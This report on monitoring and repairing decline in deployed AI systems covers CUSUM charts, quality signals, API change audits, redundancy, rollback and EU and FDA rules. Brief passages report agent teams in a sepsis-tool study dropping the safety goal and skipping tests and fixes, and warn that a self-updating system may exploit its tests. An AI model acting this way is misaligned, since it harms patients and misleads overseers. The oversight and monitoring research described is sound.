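The paired test suits a single decision, such as whether to release a new version. An operator who repeated it every day at 5% significance would get a false alarm about every 20 days, and would still miss a small decline that never looks significant on any one day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Each day, the operator updates a running total S:

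S = max(0, S + x − k).

Here x is the day's failure rate and k is an allowance, usually set halfway between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to catch. On a normal day x is below k, so S falls, but never below zero. When failures increase, S climbs until it reaches a threshold and sets off an alarm.

Suppose an operator runs the same 200 prompts every day. The system normally fails 10% of them, and the operator wants to catch a rise to 15%, so the allowance is 0.125. In this invented example, the failure rate rises to 15% on day 4. S then grows by an average of 0.025 a day and reaches a threshold of 0.1 after about four days.

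| Day | Failure rate | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 13.0% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 0.030 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 0.045 |
| 6 | 16.0% | 0.080 |
| 7 | 15.0% | 0.105 (alarm) |

A lower threshold shortens the delay in detecting a decline but causes more false alarms. If each prompt fails independently, chance typically moves the daily failure rate by about two percentage points. With the underlying rate steady at 10%, false alarms would be more than a century apart on average. Halving the threshold to 0.05 would cut the delay to about two days, but would cause a false alarm about every year and a half. An operator with 100 such charts, for different tasks and regions, would then get a false alarm about every five days.

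These figures depend on knowing the normal rate. An operator who measures it on one day with 200 prompts could easily be two percentage points off. If the true rate was 12% all along, the chart with the higher threshold would raise a false alarm every two or three months. For the same reason, a real rise from 10% to 12% could go unnoticed for months.

### Monitoring without correct answers

Tests with fixed prompts cover only the tasks someone thought to include, and they can miss a fault that affects only some users, as Anthropic's tests did in 2025. Real requests would give better coverage, but they come without correct answers to check against. Operators therefore look for indirect signs of quality, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether its reasoning contradicts itself, or whether users come back.

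Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such signals give warning when a model fails during a long conversation. In the first of two experiments, each model worked through 48 school mathematics problems, with the information in each problem revealed over four to nine turns. It did every problem twice, once with its own earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but that difference could be due to chance.

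The second experiment used conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse or payments from a budget, then asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the correct answer to each question. To keep harder questions from causing the decline, Şenol first measured how difficult each kind of question was for each model. Some conversations stayed at one level of difficulty, and others changed level at set turns. Şenol ran each of three models on the same 30 conversations twice, once with the full history and once with a correct summary of the current state in place of the history.

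| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed easy. After turn 20, it was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. The experiment can't show which part of the history caused the collapse, because the summary shortened the context, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state all at once.

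Most of the signals showed no sign of the collapse. The table shows their values for GPT-4o-mini with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of the reasoning in repeated answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |

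A model with the wrong number of crates in its context can reason from that number without contradicting itself, and in almost the same words each time. Agreement among repeated answers fell slowly, and after most of the accuracy had been lost. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved.

Şenol also fed the measures into CUSUM and four other automatic detectors. These detectors need a normal period for comparison, but with the full history there wasn't one, because accuracy fell from the first turn even in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour. When the detectors tracked accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors based on the other measures caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

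The conversations with correct summaries gave the detectors an easier task, because accuracy changed only when the difficulty did. Even so, a CUSUM on accuracy caught only 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B, partly because it was designed so that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A version without that delay, which Şenol built after seeing the results, caught 13 to 15 of 18 in each of the three models, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanging conversations. Tracking accuracy also requires the correct answers. The same detector can track contradictions without them, but it then caught only 5 to 8 of 18 changes and gave the earlier alarm in only 4 of the 14 conversations where both detectors reacted.

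One conversation also contains too little information. If accuracy is normally 80% and a detector averages the last 20 turns, accuracy must drop by at least 24 points for a single check at 5% significance to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging six conversations reduces this minimum to 10 points, and averaging 18 reduces it to 5. Repeated checks raise all three figures. In simulations with the real detectors, a single conversation revealed only drops of about 50 points. Pooling conversations is therefore the most promising result in the study, although Şenol had only two pooled sets of unchanging conversations per model, far too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate.

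The three models are old and fairly weak, and even the hardest questions were too easy for the experiment to work on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. So the size of the collapse may not apply to today's leading models. But the reason the signals failed applies more widely, because any model that reasons soundly from a wrong premise will look consistent. Şenol did not test signals based on the probabilities the model gives to each token.

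The Fatigue Index, from *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), combines three measurements taken as a model writes: how little it attends to the prompt, how far its activations have moved since the end of the prompt, and whether its uncertainty about the next token is unusually high or low. The index tracked repetition closely in outputs of up to 120 tokens, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. When it was calculated from only the first 20 tokens, the correlation was about 0.4, so the index is better at recognising repetition than at predicting it. Some of the correlation arises because repetitive text lowers uncertainty almost by definition. The index requires access to the model's internal activations, and Marwah and colleagues say it doesn't cover factual errors.

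### What outsiders can test

Customers who reach a model through an API can't see those activations, and often can't tell whether the same model is still behind the name. OpenAI used to return a code with each answer to identify its server configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. Even names that specify a dated version returned dozens. OpenAI doesn't publish what the codes mean, and a new code doesn't imply worse answers, but an outside test has to tolerate this much routine change.

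Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, test for changes in a model using few tokens. They send very short prompts at temperature zero and keep those that don't always produce the same first token. On these prompts, two tokens have almost equal scores, and rounding determines which one the model outputs. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model would still give three identical answers to one such prompt a quarter of the time, but it would do so on five prompts at once only about 0.1% of the time.

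On nine small models with deliberate changes, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.90 for telling changed models from unchanged ones. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $67 for a slightly less accurate older method. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The replacement may well have been better. The method detects any change, so a customer still needs a paired test to find out whether quality fell.

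When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare a service's answers with it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank the service's answer among answers from the genuine copy. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally likely. But an honest provider may use a different temperature or system prompt, which also shifts the ranks.

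*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate such settings from cheating, in particular from a provider that sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. For each response, it calculates

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise is the total of −log(probability) that the genuine model gives to the tokens in the response. Honest settings shift all the responses together, so the method first chooses the temperature that brings the z scores as close to zero overall as it can. It then counts the responses that still have a z above 3. An occasional answer from another model tends to stand out in this way.

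Across 26 services that seemed honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the chance of detecting 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 tests. It was 33% and 42% in two tests that limited an earlier release of the same Qwen model to short responses. In the remaining test, which used longer responses from that earlier release on its developer's own platform, the method detected nothing, even with 400 requests. With the same allowance for honest settings, the test by Zhu and colleagues detected none of the substitutions it was tried on, though their paper reports good results without that allowance.

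### Weighing users' complaints

Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so customers who suspected a decline in September 2026 couldn't use either of those audits. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports complaints that Astra had become much worse within days of its release and that OpenAI was sending some users, especially Chinese speakers, to weaker models. It also recommends a web page that claims to identify a model from the "random" numbers it picks. Models do tend to favour certain numbers, but the item gives no false-alarm rate for the page, and a different system prompt could also change the numbers.

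Users reportedly complain that a system has got worse after every major release, so their complaints are weak evidence that anything has changed. Suppose complaints follow 90% of releases that have a real fault and 70% of those that don't. If one release in five has a fault, complaints raise the probability of a fault only from 20% to 24%. Complaints can also increase because a product has more users, or because users move on to harder tasks once the easy ones have worked.

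Primary statements are stronger evidence. Tibo announced that month that the Codex team had fixed several quality defects affecting Astra. This confirms that some users had real problems, but not that OpenAI sent them to lesser models. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, concerns a different model and gives no cause, so it isn't evidence about Astra either way.

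Anthropic traced two waves of complaints to specific faults. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about two days. The Codex investigation of October 2025, however, found only small faults. These cases don't show how often complaints are right, because companies rarely report on complaints that didn't lead them to a fault.

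Complaints are more useful when they include details that engineers can trace. At the start of that investigation, neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed a problem. Tibo says the team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The team also modelled how user retention varied with software version, server cluster and hardware. The results gave some support to the tests that had pointed to older machines.

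A customer can produce similar evidence with saved work. A firm that kept 500 prompts and Astra's graded answers from launch day could run the prompts again with the same settings and count the losses and gains. If the grades differed on 50 prompts, 32 losses against 18 gains would be significant at the 5% level, while 28 against 22 would not. A test this small would miss a loss of one point, but a decline as severe as the complaints described should be obvious.

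## Containing and repairing decline

When operators find that a system has got worse, they must first limit the harm, then repair the fault without causing another. Both steps are easier if engineers have worked out in advance what can fail.

### Listing failures in advance

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers fill in a table before a system goes into use. Each row covers one kind of failure, with its causes, the signals that would reveal it, the harm it would do and the controls that would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI, and the last row below draws on their version. A sentinel case is an input with a known correct answer that the operator runs regularly.

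| Failure | Cause | Signal | Severity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weight | Bit flip or defective chip | Weights in memory no longer match the original file | From no effect to useless answers for everyone on that server | Error-correcting memory, regular comparison, a clean copy to reload |
| Faulty prompt change | New instruction tested on too few tasks | Losses in a paired test, complaints soon after a release | Often a small loss, but for many users at once | Staged release, a record of every version, rollback |
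| Input drift | New users, sensors, policies or documents | A shift in the inputs, errors on sentinel cases | Slow and uneven, possibly serious for one group | Monitoring, cautious routing, retesting the affected cases |

The signals differ in quality because only some have an exact reference. A corrupted weight can be compared with the original file, but drift has no such reference because the inputs are expected to vary. Karamat and colleagues describe an earlier method for detecting corruption, LM-Fix, that runs a fixed input through the model and compares the final layer's output with a stored record. It needs up to 5% more memory and misses bit flips that barely change the output for that input.

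Engineers often rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. A corrupted weight scored 9, 2 and 6 gets 108, and so does a faulty prompt change scored 4, 9 and 3. The products are equal even though the corrupted weight could do much more harm, so it is safer to deal with the most severe rows first.

### Redundancy and shared causes

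A backup helps only if it works when the main system fails. Two independent systems that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each system's failures come from a cause that affects both at once. The chance that both fail is then about

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 = 3.5%.

| Systems | All fail, independent causes | All fail, 30% of failures shared |
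|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

After the third system, further copies bring almost nothing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same kind of floor for majority votes.

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 test that independently written versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with programs from 12 language models. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Mixing prompt styles made almost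 no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed.

The overlap can be far greater when agents work together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If the two fail equally often, each one fails on about 95% of the tasks the other fails. Sharing a model doesn't explain all of this overlap, because some tasks are hard for any model and the second agent may inherit the first one's mistakes. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing that model from a different company made no further detectable difference.

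Different models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Voting among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, which limits any vote or router among them to 94.8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together had predicted that all would fail on about 2%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true limit may be higher. Getting close to the limit is also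 difficult. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but the best of four automatic selectors achieved only about 9% of that gain, which could be due to chance.

Shared failures have the opposite effect in a chain where every stage must succeed, making the chain more reliable. If four stages each succeed on 75% of tasks, the chain succeeds on 32% of tasks when their failures are independent, 75% when they always fail on the same tasks, and none when their failures never overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often stages fail together and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, adding four joint measurements to the original ten raised this guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%.

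### Agents that check each other

A team of agents can miss a problem that one agent would have dealt with. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build a tool that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers did the work. The instructions called for a tool that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no tool could do both.

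The teams sacrificed more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the tool caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Review among agents did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results more reliable. A group chat partly helped with two of the models. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished product and allowed to change any file.

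Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished tool or to attempt a fix when they found harm. Accounting for these differences reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same remedy brought teams close to single agents on four of the five models, but missed tests and fixes explained less of the gap. The practical lesson for operators is to give one agent or person the duty and authority to fix the whole product, since another reviewer may add little.

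### Failing gracefully

A system can degrade gracefully by declining a task, passing it to a person or switching to something simpler. Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the risk, starting with extra logging, then pausing, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and finally isolating the system. For agents, they recommend that a separate program, which the agent cannot disable, check each consequential action before it takes effect.

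A failing AI system can hand work to people only if there are enough of them to do it. Suppose a firm sorts 10,000 invoices a day, and its system passes 2% of them, or 200, to clerks who can check 250 a day. If drift raises the share to 6%, the clerks receive 600 a day and their backlog grows by 350 a day. They may then start approving invoices without reading them properly. The firm needs to decide beforehand which work can wait when the system is at its worst.

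A simpler fallback might be a fixed rule, an older model or no model, as when the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis warnings. It should share as few causes of failure with the main system as possible. An older model on the same servers would not protect against a serving fault. An unused fallback may also develop faults, so it needs regular tests with real requests.

### Staged release and rollback

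In a staged release, a change goes to a small share of users first. Most of the benefit comes from limiting failures while the operator waits to learn that something is wrong. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and a faulty change raises the failure rate from 10% to 12%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 3,000 requests with the change and as many without it. If the operator learns whether each request succeeded only after a week, a full release causes about 14,000 extra failures before the operator can detect the problem. With a release to 1% of users, collecting the requests takes three days and getting the results takes another week, but the change causes only about 200 extra failures in that time.

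The first group of users to receive a new version has to resemble the rest. Anthropic's bug that deleted old reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a trial group of continuously active users would never have encountered it. An operator can also run a new version in shadow mode, where it receives copies of real requests but users see only the old version's answers. This protects users from the new version's bad answers, but the operator can't learn how they would have responded to its answers.

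Rollback restores an earlier version of a system. It works only if it restores the whole configuration that passed the tests, including prompts, tools and settings as well as weights. It can bring back an older fault that the newer version had fixed, and it can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a message or deleting a file that has no backup. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend reversible actions wherever possible, and controls on what an agent keeps in its memory, since a false record there can outlast the faulty version that wrote it.

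### Saved checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data needed to continue. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely loses more work at each failure. A formula that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval as roughly

√(2 × time to save × mean time between failures).

If saving takes one minute and the run fails every three hours on average, the interval should be about 19 minutes.

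The formula assumes that someone notices each failure at once. Silent corruption may go undetected for days, and checkpoints saved in the meantime will contain it too. A developer who keeps only the last three days of checkpoints can't recover from corruption that began a week ago. Karamat and colleagues add that some systems save checkpoints in pieces or as a series of changes, so one damaged piece may make later checkpoints unusable. Some older checkpoints are therefore worth keeping, with a record that lets engineers verify each one before they need it.

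### Matching the repair to the loss

Retraining is the most general repair, but it changes many weights at once and can damage skills that still worked. Replay reduces that risk. A smaller repair is enough for some losses.

| Cause of the loss | Suitable repair | Problem the repair can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights | Reload a verified copy and replace any faulty chip | The saved copy may be corrupt too |
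| Compression | Use the original file or a less compressed one | Higher running costs |
| Fine-tuning | Restore the earlier weights, or retrain with replay | The new skill is lost, or replay protects only some old ones |
| Bad training data | Restore a model from before the bad data, or clean the data and retrain | Cleaning removes rare but sound material |
| Long session | Start again from a checked summary | The summary leaves out something the task needs |
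| Serving fault | Roll back the software, prompt or setting | An older fault returns |
| New mix of inputs | Retrain with more recent examples | The model forgets cases that have become rare |
| New correct answers | Correct or remove outdated examples, then retrain | Too few new examples at first |

A model whose predicted risks are too extreme may need only recalibration. The operator fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes and adjusts each prediction:

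new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

For the intensive-care model whose slope had fallen to 0.71, b would be about 0.71, which makes its predictions less extreme. The adjustment doesn't change the model's weights, so it causes no forgetting. But as long as b is positive, it also leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

### Failure reports and reliability growth

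Repairing one failure doesn't stop it from recurring. In a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), staff record each failure, find its cause, change the system and then check that the failure rate has fallen before they close the case. For an AI agent, Pan and colleagues want the record to include the exact configuration, the information and tools the agent used, its permissions, any human intervention, the failure's severity, the repair and the amount of use.

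Suppose an agent fails 40 times in 20,000 tasks, engineers fix a cause, and the agent fails 15 times in the next 15,000. Its failure rate has halved, from 2 to 1 per 1,000 tasks. If failures are independent, a fall this large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If failures cluster enough to double the variance, as Waymo's exits from autonomous mode did, the probability rises to about 6%. The engineers should then keep the case open and collect more data.

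Over many such repairs, the failure rate should decline, which engineers call reliability growth. A common model, based on a pattern that J. T. Duane described in 1964, gives the total number of failures after t tasks as

N(t) = c × tᵇ,

where b below 1 means that the system is improving. If b is 0.6 and the first 10,000 tasks produce 100 failures, the first 100,000 will produce about 400. The average rate falls from 10 to 4 per 1,000, and the rate at the end of the period is 2.4 per 1,000.

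Such a curve suits a product that receives many small fixes, but replacing the model can sharply raise or lower the failure rate. Pan and colleagues therefore propose including the model version, tools and memory rules as variables in the analysis. They note that researchers still lack the long-term field records of AI agents needed for this analysis.

### When a repair makes old evidence expire

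Replacing a worn bearing with an identical one restores the machine that engineers originally tested, but retraining a model or rewriting its prompt produces a different system that the original tests did not cover. An agent that handles 500 tasks a week takes six weeks to complete the 3,000 error-free tasks needed to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy. If its developer changes the system every week and the count restarts each time, the operator can never support a claim above about 99.4%.

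Discarding all earlier test evidence after every small change is probably too strict. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting only the affected parts, which works well for a tool with a clear boundary. It works less well for changes to a model's weights, because training on one subject can harm performance on another that seems unrelated. A paired test against the previous version can carry some of the old evidence forward, but only for the tasks it includes. Keeping a version fixed preserves more of the evidence but rules out repairs, and drift can still make that evidence out of date.

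The problem is hardest for systems that change themselves. Pan and colleagues propose treating every lasting self-update as a repair, with its own version number, an independent test and a comparison of failure rates before and after. They also recommend that a person approve consequential changes. A higher test score may only mean that the system is exploiting the test.

### What the rules require

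The EU's AI Act makes part of this loop a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under *Chapter IX*, providers must have a plan for post-market monitoring, in which they collect and review experience from the system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation.

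These duties will take effect later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized will get more flexibility in post-market monitoring.

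Under the amendment, when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, reports of serious incidents will usually go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

New legal rules could also give some providers a reason to put off a needed repair. Cooley explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the rules start can stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly.

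The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of AI medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may never produce a single clear event to report. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request did not impose any new requirements.

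The FDA has also addressed repairs that change the product. Its December 2024 guidance describes a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes to a device and how it will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework includes monitoring after release. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on the literature and on three NIST workshops with practitioners. It covers six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts (RadarFirst, *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*). The report identifies gaps and open questions in each category but is not a methods manual. Practitioners consulted for the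 report repeatedly said they needed guidance on how to monitor deployed systems.
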